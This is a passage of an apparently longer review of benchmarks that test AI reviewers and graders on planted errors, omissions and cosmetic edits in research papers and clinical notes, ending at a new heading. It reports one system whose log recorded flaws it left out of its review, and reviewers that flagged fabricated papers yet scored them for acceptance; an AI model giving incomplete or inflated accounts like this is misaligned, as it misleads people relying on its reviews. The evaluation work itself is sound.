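GPT-5.5 found nearly half of the local mathematical edits, which change the page least. The misses are consistent with surface matching, but a reviewer that only matched surface form should have found almost none of these edits. A detection also required GPT-5.5 to quote the right passage and give an explanation that the matching judge accepted, so in many cases it must have worked out that the altered symbol was wrong.

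The high detection rate for experimental errors is weaker evidence of reading than it seems, because a model can recognize some of these errors without following the rest of the study. For example, a sentence about reporting only the best run describes a well-known bad practice. To catch other errors, such as a reversed cause and effect, the model may have to compare the text with the results. The published figures don't separate the two kinds.

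One of the researchers examined ten errors from each class and judged 8 of the mathematical errors and 7 of the false claims to be valid edits. GPT-5.5 found the false claims far more often, so invalid edits don't explain why the mathematical errors were so hard to find. The model may have detected some altered symbols but treated them as typos not worth reporting.

Passage-by-passage reading raised the rate for mathematical edits by only 1.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a summary of the earlier text adds little because a reader can find these errors within a single equation. But their check accepted a mathematical edit only if it conflicted with other evidence, usually the same quantity elsewhere in the paper. A summary should help a reader notice such conflicts unless it omits the exact symbols, which probably happens often because a summary of a long derivation can't reproduce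 every subscript.

The figures for faulty reasoning are the least certain. The paper's introduction gives 36.8% and 68.4% instead of 60% and 70%. The introduction's figures match 7 and 13 errors out of 19, and the other pair matches 6 and 7 out of 10, so both pairs are based on very few errors.

A second breakdown, for the four cheaper models on all 74 papers, seems to reverse the ranking, but it is too incomplete to confirm or overturn it. In this breakdown, OpenAIReview detects 68.3% of computation errors and 48.5% of experimental ones. Every error type has a higher rate than the overall 45.4%, which can happen only if some errors are left out, and the totals do omit 970 of the 9,285 cases. If all the missing cases were local mathematical edits, the rate for that class would be about 39%, again the lowest of the four.

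Results also varied by field. With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 91.8% of the errors in econometrics but 45.7% in computational complexity, where papers consist largely of proofs. In mathematics, a single pass found 23 of 29 errors, while OpenAIReview found 18. Each field had only three papers, so one unusual paper can change the result considerably.

Other benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers struggle with small symbolic changes, not with technical errors generally. In SPECS, both systems detected correctness errors more often than any other type. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-5, reading each paper in one pass, caught 78.0% of the errors in a method's logic but only 44.9% of the passages with exaggerated rhetoric. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a smaller gap, catching 58.3% and 42.0%. Exaggeration is mainly a matter of wording, so a reviewer that matched surface features should have found it easier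 to catch than a broken argument.

Not every model finds logical errors more often than exaggerations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 34.0% of the logical errors planted by o4-mini and 46.2% of the exaggerations. Exaggeration may be hard to report as an error because real papers contain so much of it.

### Pooling several models

Different models miss partly different errors. The detection rate rose from 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone to 83.3% when Nguyen and colleagues counted errors reported by any of six models using OpenAIReview. The other five models caught about 40% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Litvak saw a larger gain in psychology papers, where the best system caught 71 of 100 errors and all systems together caught 93.

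The gain is still much smaller than it would be if the models' misses were independent. To estimate the rate in that case, we multiply the six miss rates together:

1 − (0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670) ≈ 0.993

Even combined, the six models missed 16.7% of the errors. If their misses were independent, together they would have missed fewer than 1%, so the models often miss the same errors. Adding a seventh similar model would probably help little.

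Some of these planted errors may not be real errors. In the sample of 40 edits from the same benchmark, 7 (17.5%) were invalid or ambiguous, which is close to the share of planted errors that no model found. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the models mostly missed the doubtful edits, together they found nearly all the valid ones. Finding out would require inspecting each missed error.

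Pooling also combines the false alarms, so if six models each make a different mistaken complaint, the author receives all six. The benchmark counted only detections, so the 83.3% figure measures what the models could find together, not whether the combined review would be usable. Another model could check each comment before it reaches the author, but it might also remove correct ones.

### Which rates can be compared?

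The headline results come from quite different tests:

| Benchmark | Planted errors | Who wrote them | What counted as a detection | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | One in each damaged machine-learning paper | Two models, with easy errors removed | The right excerpt | GPT-5, 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | Usually more than ten in each machine-learning paper | Eight models | A finding with the same meaning | GPT-5, 51.4% in one pass |
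| *SciReview* | A few in each expert-written text | Experts | Several scoring rules | GPT-5.4, 62% before penalties |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 in papers from an AI conference | A language model | Explicit identification in a review | AAAI-26 system, 63.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | About 15 per damaged copy, in eight fields | Gemini 3 Flash | The right passage and a matching explanation | GPT-5.5, 71.6% |

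The safest comparisons are between systems tested on the same errors with the same matching rule. These comparisons support the claims that GPT-5.5 finds more errors with OpenAIReview than in one pass, and that the AAAI-26 system finds more than a single prompt. The difference between 39.1% and 71.6% does not show that GPT-5.5 is nearly twice as good as GPT-5, because the errors and matching rules also differed.

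Newer models are probably better at finding planted errors, but these benchmarks offer little direct evidence of it. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often failed to detect any errors, and replaced it with Sonnet 4.5. Most other comparisons are between models of about the same age. A direct measurement would require running several generations of models on the same set of errors, preferably one that none of them had helped to write or filter.

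The prompts also differed. Xi and colleagues asked only for errors, while Biswas and colleagues asked for a complete review, which has to cover other things too. In 2023, Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 gave more useful answers to targeted questions than to a general request for a review. The single prompt's 42.9% in SPECS may therefore understate what the same model would find if asked only for errors.

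Strict matching lowers detection rates, but it can't explain why FLAWS has the lowest rates, since a model there only had to point to the right text. *ProReviewer* mentions that free-form reviews could inflate detection rates, because the judge may credit a comment merely for being on the same topic as the planted error.

The newest models in the five larger benchmarks are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none was released after the middle of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues ran every model without its reasoning mode, and Tu and colleagues did the same for all but one of theirs. Current systems with reasoning switched on may well find more errors than these figures suggest.

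## Do graders notice that something has been removed?

Most of the errors in those benchmarks are visible in the text, such as a reversed inequality or an exaggerated claim. An omission leaves no odd wording to react to, so a grader can detect it only by comparing the text with what the document should contain. Omissions are therefore a good test of whether graders respond to more than surface form, and graders generally do badly on it.

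Deleting a fact cleanly from a document is hard, because the same fact often appears in more than one place. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove single facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

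### Seven errors that no system found

To make the errors in his ten psychology papers hard enough for the models, Litvak had to delete text as well as alter it. From one paper he removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, and from another the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the general-purpose models alone found 91 of them. Refine.ink, one of the two commercial tools, costs about $50 a paper and found only 57 errors on its own, but it added more to the best model's findings than any other system. It was among the weakest at spotting incomplete reporting.

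All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with its disclosure that the study was preregistered (its plan was filed in advance). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several measures and reported only the ones that worked.

All seven missed errors were omissions, but Litvak doesn't state how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is. Seven errors picked at random would all be omissions only 0.6% of the time if 50 of the 100 were omissions, but 20% of the time if 80 were. He has published the errors, so anyone could count the omissions.

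The seven also need more checking than the other 93. Litvak worked alone, with Claude's help, and only spot-checked the errors. If a deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the paper, no system should have reported it missing, but the benchmark would record a miss for every system. Without false-alarm figures, we don't know how often the systems ask for information that a paper already contains.

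### Finding a gap with both versions to compare

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) makes the task much easier by giving the model the original text along with a copy that has about a tenth of its lines deleted. The model is asked to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from the software site GitHub. In the poetry tasks, the prompt presented the shortened copy as a student's attempt to recite the poem.

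The score, F1, combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists) with precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall, but only a tenth of its list would be correct, so its F1 would be about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
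|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.3% | 37.7% | 28.7% | 30.6% |

A short computer program could do this perfectly. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but the two models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the average length of the input. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long gap lets a model keep reciting, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it.

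They attribute the difficulty to the attention mechanism in transformers, which matches each position in a text against "keys" belonging to other positions. A deleted line has no key in the shortened copy. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average, without reasoning, rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

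This is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find. That information would help a person too.

The comparison with added text has a similar weakness. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. With deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. But a reader can spot a line about Hogwarts in a poem or a program without seeing the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would be a fairer comparison.

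In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had these 2025 models at the top, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. They are also an uncertain guide to grading. A reviewer's job is harder because there is no original to compare with, but a reviewer doesn't have to list the exact lines that are missing. A model that loses track of the lines in a long poem might still detect that a drug trial has no control group, because trials usually have one.

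### Newer graders on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested newer models on a task closer to real grading. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note, and a second model can then check the note against the transcript. The main test contained 495 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

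Fox and colleagues used the same paired measure as Farrow and colleagues, on which 0.5 is chance. They tested eight versions of a grader, all using the same GPT-family model without reasoning. These scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

The low end of the omission range is slightly unfair. Four of the eight versions had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so they were right to ignore omissions. But the four that also had to look for important gaps scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

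Telling the grader to look for gaps mostly made it flag more notes overall. Among the versions that gave a single yes-or-no verdict, this instruction raised the share flagged from 9.6% to 40.3% for notes with omissions and from 8.9% to 31.8% for sound notes. Sensitivity, calculated as d′, rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

On a smaller set of pairs, reasoning raised one version's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but scores on added and altered content also rose and remained higher. A Gemini model, which can't run without reasoning, did better on single notes. One version flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and no more than 3.6% of sound ones.

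### Knowing what to look for

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing entry to notice that it is absent. They planted errors in answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. For wrongly included answers, models' detection rate was 30 percentage points above their false-alarm rate on correct keys. For missing answers, the difference was only 9 points, and its confidence interval included zero. These models also ran without reasoning.

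If graders miss omissions because they don't think of the missing item, a list of things to check should help. Fox and colleagues built a system that lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. It scored 0.79 on omissions, while three runs of the best of the eight versions scored 0.53 to 0.65 on the same pairs. Putting a similar list in an ordinary prompt and asking for one overall score helped much less, so checking each fact separately matters too.

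Even so, these methods miss most omissions. A fuller version of the system flagged a note if any fact the system rated critical was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow much the same procedure, with reasoning, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Reviewers of a new research paper have no complete version to compare it with, so they have to rely on knowledge of similar papers to work out what is missing. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in 500 language-technology papers, partly by removing baselines, experimental details or ablation studies (experiments that switch off one component at a time). They told the models which aspect of the paper to examine. In a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4o identified 45.9%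 of the flaws, while people identified 82.0%.

Giving GPT-4o extracts from related papers raised its rate to 61.9%, which suggests that it missed some flaws because it didn't know what was normal in the field. Three other models gained only 4 to 6 points, perhaps because they made less use of the extracts. The averages also include flaws that aren't omissions, such as unsuitable datasets, so they don't isolate how well the models detect deletions.

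Another approach is to learn from experts what belongs in a document. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a system on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would include in a summary. The system then flags important sentences that an AI-written summary leaves out. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. Part of that lead could come from flagging more sentences.

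### Poor reading or reasonable restraint?

A grader may read a paper well and still not object to a deletion. Many sound psychology papers lack a statement that they report every measure. When Litvak deletes that statement from a paper, the result looks like one of these, so a grader that accepts them has no reason to reject it. He thinks a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, and some would, but asking for every detail a paper might have included would mostly waste the authors' time.

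Restraint is a much weaker explanation when the missing information is essential, such as how the researchers calculated their main outcome. It also doesn't explain some of the misses in clinical notes. Fox and colleagues had a physician examine ten notes on which their fact-checking system and the best of the eight graders disagreed. The physician, who was one of the authors but didn't know which verdict came from which, agreed with the system every time. The deleted facts included an allergy to an antibiotic, which is a substantive omission rather than a stylistic one.

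To separate the two explanations, a tester could include harmless deletions. Before the test, experts would sort possible deletions into harmless ones (a repeated sentence or a digression), minor details and essential information. The deleted passages should be about equally long and come from similar parts of the paper. The tester would then compare how often the grader complains that something is missing at that point:

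| Unaltered paper | Harmless deletion | Minor detail deleted | Essential information deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often | It reads and shows restraint |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | It misses omissions or doesn't report them |
| Rarely | Often | Often | Often | It reacts to breaks in the text |
| Often | Often | Often | Often | It asks for more whatever the paper contains |

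A grader in the second row might still have noticed the gap, so the tester should also ask directly whether the paper contains the information. The grader may also make a valid complaint but put it in the wrong category. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that a language model sometimes treated missing detail about methods as a problem with presentation rather than soundness. A matching judge who accepted only complaints about soundness would count these as misses.

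The notes of Fox and colleagues already contain something close to this control. In 57 pairs, they removed one statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note, so a reader could still find the information. They also rated how much each fact mattered. The best of the eight graders scored as follows:

| Deletion | Paired score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Fact completely removed | 0.69 |
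| Fragment of the fact left | 0.61 |
| Full restatement left | 0.53 |
| Critical fact | 0.68 |
| Supporting fact | 0.59 |
| Peripheral fact | 0.57 |

Fox and colleagues count it as a failure when the grader misses the deletion of a fact that is restated elsewhere, since a doctor may look for an examination finding under its own heading and not see it. But if the test is whether the grader reads for content, a score near chance is about right in these cases, because the information is still there. The grader seems to react weakly to lost information rather than to the deletion itself. It also reacts more when the fact matters more, as we would expect if it were overlooking minor losses on purpose.

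The evidence that graders notice when something has been removed is weak. Critical facts made up 57% of the complete removals but only 39% of the deletions that left a restatement, so importance may partly explain why the grader flagged the two at different rates. Fox and colleagues also removed some facts both ways. The grader flagged more of the complete removals, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

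## Does a planted flaw change the review or the score?

In most of the tests on research papers, the model's task was to find errors. An ordinary review also has to cover novelty, clarity and importance, and usually comes with a score. A model that can find a flaw when asked to look for one might still leave it out of the review, or mention it without lowering the score.

Dycke and Gurevych damaged the reasoning in published papers and found that none of 12 AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the damage than to harmless edits. This result is about average reactions, mostly by models from 2024 and 2025. In a later test on many of the same damaged papers, the best system mentioned about a quarter of the flaws.

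### Breaking the links in a paper's argument

In the study, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026, Dycke and Gurevych define soundness using four levels. A method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support a finding, which is what a paper claims to contribute. In the invented sleep study from earlier, the method is comparing a course with a waiting list. The result is that the time to fall asleep fell by 20 minutes in the course group and 5 in the waiting-list group. The conclusion is that the course group improved more, and the finding is that the course helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster.

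The formal version works down from the top:

- A paper is sound if all its findings are sound.
- A finding f is sound if all its conclusions C(f) are sound and together support f.
- A conclusion c is sound if all its results R(c) are sound and together support c.
- A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

C(f) and R(c) contain only what the argument needs, so one broken link makes the whole paper unsound. A reader can check the links between results, conclusions and findings using mainly the paper itself, whereas judging the method takes outside knowledge. The edits therefore targeted those links:

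| Edit | What GPT-4o-mini did | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition | A speech model that beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models now beats "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a result that the experiments don't support | After a 5% gain in accuracy, the text adds "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
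| Result | Negated or weakened a result that a conclusion depends on | A consistency score for ChatGPT changes from 0.907 to 0.807 in a table |

GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's chain of reasoning and ranked the findings by their relevance to the paper's goal. It then damaged the part connected to the top-ranked finding and edited the related passages to match. If a checking step rejected the result, it tried again with the next finding. About 86% of the edits were in the running text, and the rest were in tables and figure captions.

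This produced 391 damaged copies of 133 papers accepted by AI or language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. Another 540 copies had one of the four kinds of cosmetic edit described earlier, such as changed spelling or layout.

### Twelve reviewers and three measures

Nine of the reviewers were general-purpose models prompted to write a conference review. Five had a generic prompt, and four had one that included the conference's guidelines. Two more, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were fine-tuned on peer reviews. The last, TreeReview, broke the reviewing task into a tree of questions.

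Each reviewer read the original papers and the edited copies. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the review of each copy differed from the review of its original. A reviewer that noticed the flaw should raise more points about soundness, make proportionally fewer positive statements and give a lower score.

They tested each reviewer on each measure, which makes 36 tests of whether damaged copies had a different effect from cosmetic ones. Two of the 36 gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). After correction for the number of tests, none did. The table shows a selection, along with the artificial reviewer that they built to react to every planted flaw:

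| Reviewer | Separation index | Lowest of its three p-values, uncorrected | Overlap of statements after cosmetic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial reviewer | 1.70 | Below 0.001 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, generic prompt | 0.08 | 0.06 | Not reported |
| Phi-4, generic prompt | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic prompt | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-14B, generic prompt | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
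| DeepReviewer | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| TreeReview | 0.04 | 0.12 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The separation index can't be negative, so even a reviewer that treats both kinds of edit alike will usually score above zero. We can estimate by how much. If the copies are independent and equally variable, the gap between the two average effects has a standard error of

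√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

and a reviewer with no real reaction would have an average index of about 0.05. The 12 real reviewers averaged 0.06.

The order of the real reviewers therefore means very little. Reviewer2 came first, but none of its p-values is close to significant. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that the conference guidelines may have distracted the models, because generic prompts generally did better. With differences this small, I would not change a prompt on that evidence.<br>

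### Harmless edits changed the reviews too

Cosmetic edits had almost no effect on average, but individual reviews changed a good deal. For 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the statements in the review of the original with those in the review of a cosmetically edited copy. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of statements the two reviews share divided by the number of distinct statements across the two. The index ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. If each review makes ten statements, the two share about four at 0.27 and about seven at 0.57.

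Dycke and Gurevych conclude that the reviewers are highly sensitive to superficial changes. That may be true, but the comparison also needs a second review of the unchanged paper as a control. The two reviewers with the lowest overlap, DeepReviewer and Reviewer2, ran with settings that add randomness to their output, so their reviews would have differed somewhat even without an edit. The other models ran at temperature zero, which removes most but not always all of this randomness. Some of the measured change also comes from matching errors, since GPT-4o-mini classified statements as the same or different and was right in 78% of a sample of 50 pairs.

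Whatever its cause, this variation makes a reaction to a planted flaw harder to detect. If nearly half of a review's content can change when the spelling changes, one new comment about the flaw will barely affect an average.

### What the null result leaves open

The non-significant difference is good evidence against a large average reaction to the damage, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. By the same rough calculation, a single test would usually detect a real gap of 0.2 standard deviations but would miss a gap of 0.1 about two times in three.

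A small average reaction can hide a useful number of detections. Suppose a reviewer spots the flaw in a quarter of the damaged papers and adds one comment about soundness each time. The average number of such comments rises by 0.25. If the count normally varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 2, that increase is only 0.125 standard deviations, and the test would miss it about half the time. A reviewer that always lists five weaknesses might drop an old one to make room for the new one, leaving the count unchanged.

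The artificial reviewer doesn't remove this doubt. It paraphrased one existing review for every copy, so its statements hardly changed after cosmetic edits (an overlap of 0.96). The real reviewers wrote a new review each time, so their statements varied more after the same kind of edits. Because the index divides by this variation, a real reviewer that reacted equally strongly to every flaw would probably get an index well below 1.70. The artificial reviewer shows only that the method can detect a strong reaction when reviews otherwise vary little.

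Some of the edits may also be too mild to deserve a lower score. Under the formal definition, a paper that exaggerates one comparison is as unsound as a paper whose main result is false, but few human reviewers would treat them alike. Machine learning researchers often claim to beat "all existing models" after comparing theirs with several, and a reviewer might reasonably object to the phrase without lowering the score. Reversing cause and effect in the main finding is much more serious. The published averages combine all these edits, so they could hide a reaction to the serious ones.

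The human check of the edits also suggests that we shouldn't expect a large change in the overall score. The specialists accepted most of the edits as damaging, but they often disagreed about which ones, even with each edit highlighted. Their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their comments show that some edits were ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant".

Two details of the set-up also made the task harder. Dycke and Gurevych removed the appendices and cut off the end of any paper that was too long for the model to handle well, so some reviewers may not have received all the evidence against a false claim. They suspect that the cuts hurt Phi-4 when the guidelines took up part of its input. Their prompts asked for a rigorous review with references to the paper, but didn't specifically tell the model to check whether the claims followed from the results.

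Dycke and Gurevych conclude more strongly that AI reviewers clearly lack the skill of checking a paper's logic. They argue that earlier studies, in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of errors, mostly tested recall. This is plausible for some errors, but their experiment differs from a direct search for errors in both the type of error and the task, so it can't show which difference explains the results. When Xi and colleagues asked models to search for errors that undermine a paper's main claims, GPT-5 found 39%, even though the benchmark excluded easy ones. A model may be able to find a broken argument and still write a review that doesn't depend on whether the argument is broken.

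These results also may not hold for the best current models, which could react more to a planted flaw. Dycke and Gurevych ran their reviewers between May and July 2025, and GPT-4o-mini, which also powered TreeReview, was a small, cheap model even then.

### Looking for the flaw itself in the review

*ProReviewer*, published in June 2026, avoids the problem with averages by checking whether each review mentions the planted flaw. It uses 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers, with one damaged version for each of the three kinds of edit. GPT-5.4 nano compared a description of the flaw with the review's list of weaknesses, and counted a detection only if it was highly confident of a match.

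The system that gives the paper its name reads one section at a time, or looks up a particular passage, and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. As it reads, it marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid. It can add a weakness to the review only by citing entries in the log. A review takes about 20 steps. The system runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained for the task, while three of its competitors used prompts with Qwen3.5-397B, a model about 50 times larger:

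| Reviewer | Model | Finding edits | Result edits | Conclusion edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
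| DeepReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

So AI reviewers do sometimes mention broken reasoning in an ordinary review, though the best one left out nearly three quarters of the flaws. This is compatible with the earlier null result, because a reviewer that mentions 19% of the flaws, as TreeReview did with the larger model, could easily show no significant change in its average score or number of comments. TreeReview may also have improved since the earlier study, where it ran on GPT-4o-mini.

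ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 comes almost entirely from edits to findings, and the two systems are equal on edits to conclusions. ProReviewer's log may explain this, because it makes the system record what a paper claims and then look for evidence. ReviewRL had the same underlying model, training stages and rewards as ProReviewer but found only 17% of the flaws, which also suggests that ProReviewer's design helped.

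However, finding edits are also where a false match seems most likely. In a sample of 50 verdicts, 88% of the judge's detections were correct. The judge's mistakes came from comments that were related to the flaw but didn't identify it, such as a general request to discuss how widely a method applies. Such a request fits almost any paper with an exaggerated claim, and many without one. If the 88% holds for all of ProReviewer's detections, its true detection rate is about 24%.

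The same judge should also have checked reviews of the undamaged originals. If ProReviewer made the same complaint about 10% of those, the planted flaw could not have caused those complaints. Dycke and Gurevych compared damaged papers with their originals but couldn't identify individual detections, while *ProReviewer* counts detections without that comparison. A combined test would count how often reviews of each version mention the flaw, then subtract the rate for the originals from the rate for the damaged papers.

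### Noticed, but left out of the review

The log also shows some of what the system detected but didn't report. *ProReviewer* examines 50 missed flaws of each kind. In 44% of the missed conclusion edits, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review listed other weaknesses. In one case, the log marked a conclusion as weak because it overstated the results, but the review listed only missing baselines and too few ablations.

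If this sample is typical, the system detected about 59% of the conclusion edits (the 27% it reported plus 44% of the 73% it didn't) and reported fewer than half of the edits it detected. The 59% is a rough estimate because the sample is small.

A review with three important criticisms may be more useful than one with twenty, so leaving out a flaw isn't always a mistake. But an unsupported conclusion usually matters more than a missing ablation, and ProReviewer may not have learned this priority in training. Its rewards covered valid actions, completeness, technical depth, references to the paper's content and closeness to the average human score, but it received no direct reward for finding a planted error.

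The other two kinds of edit produced different failures. In about half of the missed edits to results, the system didn't check the changed number against the relevant table or figure. For example, when an altered entry meant that a method no longer beat its baseline, the system still recorded the text's claim of an improvement as supported. The hardest edits to findings reversed a cause and its effect, and made up 12 of the 50 missed cases in that group. Both directions can sound reasonable, so the system had to work out which one the experiment supported.

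Even when a review mentions a problem, the verdict may not change. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance. *ProReviewer* doesn't report whether the planted flaws lowered its scores, so its 27% applies only to the written comments.

### Weaker papers draw more comments

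Real papers provide a different kind of evidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers make more comments on weaker papers, using submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 and 2022. They had no direct measure of quality, so they sorted papers in four ways and paired each paper in the weaker group with each one in the stronger group. The results for GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, the program that reads a paper passage by passage, are:

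| Basis for sorting | Stronger group | Weaker group | Pairs in which the weaker paper drew more comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Most cited per year | Rejected and never formally published | 87% |
| Conference decision | Chosen for an award or a talk, or otherwise highlighted | Rejected | 66% |
| Review scores | Highest | Lowest | 94% |
| All three | Highlighted, highly cited and highly rated | Rejected, unpublished and poorly rated | 84% |

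With each tie counted as half a pair, the overall figure was 83% (95% interval 73% to 91%), where chance would give 50%. GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 74%. Grok-4.1-Fast reached 80% with far fewer comments, about 7 on weaker papers and 2 on stronger ones.

These groups are extremes, and each contains only ten papers in the comparison that includes GPT-5.5. The lowest figure, 66%, comes from conference decisions, where the researchers drew both groups at random instead of taking the top and bottom of a ranking. Its interval is 40% to 89%, so it could be due to chance. Most conference decisions concern papers much closer in quality than these.

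The result is compatible with the experiment on broken logic because the differences between papers are much larger here. A highly cited paper and a rejected one can differ in their ideas, experiments, proofs and writing, whereas a damaged copy differs from its original in a few passages. A reviewer could respond to the differences between two papers and still miss the damage in a copy.

Presentation could explain part of the gap. Careful researchers often write more clearly, and OpenAIReview prompts the model to look for inconsistent notation and methods described too vaguely to reproduce. An untidy paper may therefore get more comments even if its science is sound, and the study doesn't control for this.

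Presentation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the prompt tells the model to ignore formatting and the extra comments weren't mainly minor. The weaker paper got more comments that GPT-5.5 rated as moderate in 91% of pairs, and more that it rated as major in 78%. Minor comments were a poor guide to quality, and three of the cheaper models made no more of them on weaker papers. If untidiness were the main cause, we would expect weaker papers to get more minor comments. But the models assigned these ratings themselves, and poor style may also lead a model to rate a paper's faults as more serious.

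GPT-5.5 may also have recognised some of the papers. The papers from 2021 and 2022 are old enough to be in its training data, as are their reviews, which the conferences published online. The model might report fewer faults in a paper if its training data showed that the paper became famous. Recognition would matter most for the highly cited papers, but it could affect all four comparisons.

A tester could separate these explanations by taking recent papers that the models haven't seen and having an editor polish the weaker ones and roughen the stronger ones without changing their content. The gap should shrink or reverse if presentation explains it, but the weaker papers should still draw more comments if the models are responding to content.

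## How much do cosmetic changes move the score?

Current AI reviewers score the same research paper about 0.1 to 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale when its wording is confident than when it is cautious. Changing the vocabulary and sentence structure has almost no effect on average. When a grader compares chatbot answers, rewriting the better one in an angry tone can reverse most of the grader's verdicts. Some of these reactions are mistakes and others are reasonable, so the size of a change doesn't show whether the grader was judging by surface form.

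### When is a reaction to style a mistake?

Clarity is part of a paper's quality, and many rubrics award marks for it. A paper is worse if readers can't work out its method, and rewriting one muddled paragraph can fix that without new research.

The line between wording and content is hard to draw as well. In the sleep study, changing "the first group did better" to "the course group did better" looks like a change of style, but it may tell the reader something new. A study should therefore show four things before its result counts as evidence of surface matching:

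1. The content stayed the same. New results, explanations and citations are content, even if a language model added them while polishing the prose.
2. The changed feature has nothing to do with what the mark is for. Better prose may raise a mark for clarity, but it shouldn't raise a mark for soundness.
3. The scores moved mostly in one direction, and by more than they vary between repeated runs.
4. The grader reacted no more strongly to a real error of similar size.

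The first three conditions establish that the grader made a mistake about style. The fourth matters because a grader can follow an argument and still overrate confident prose.

### A rewrite that changed the content

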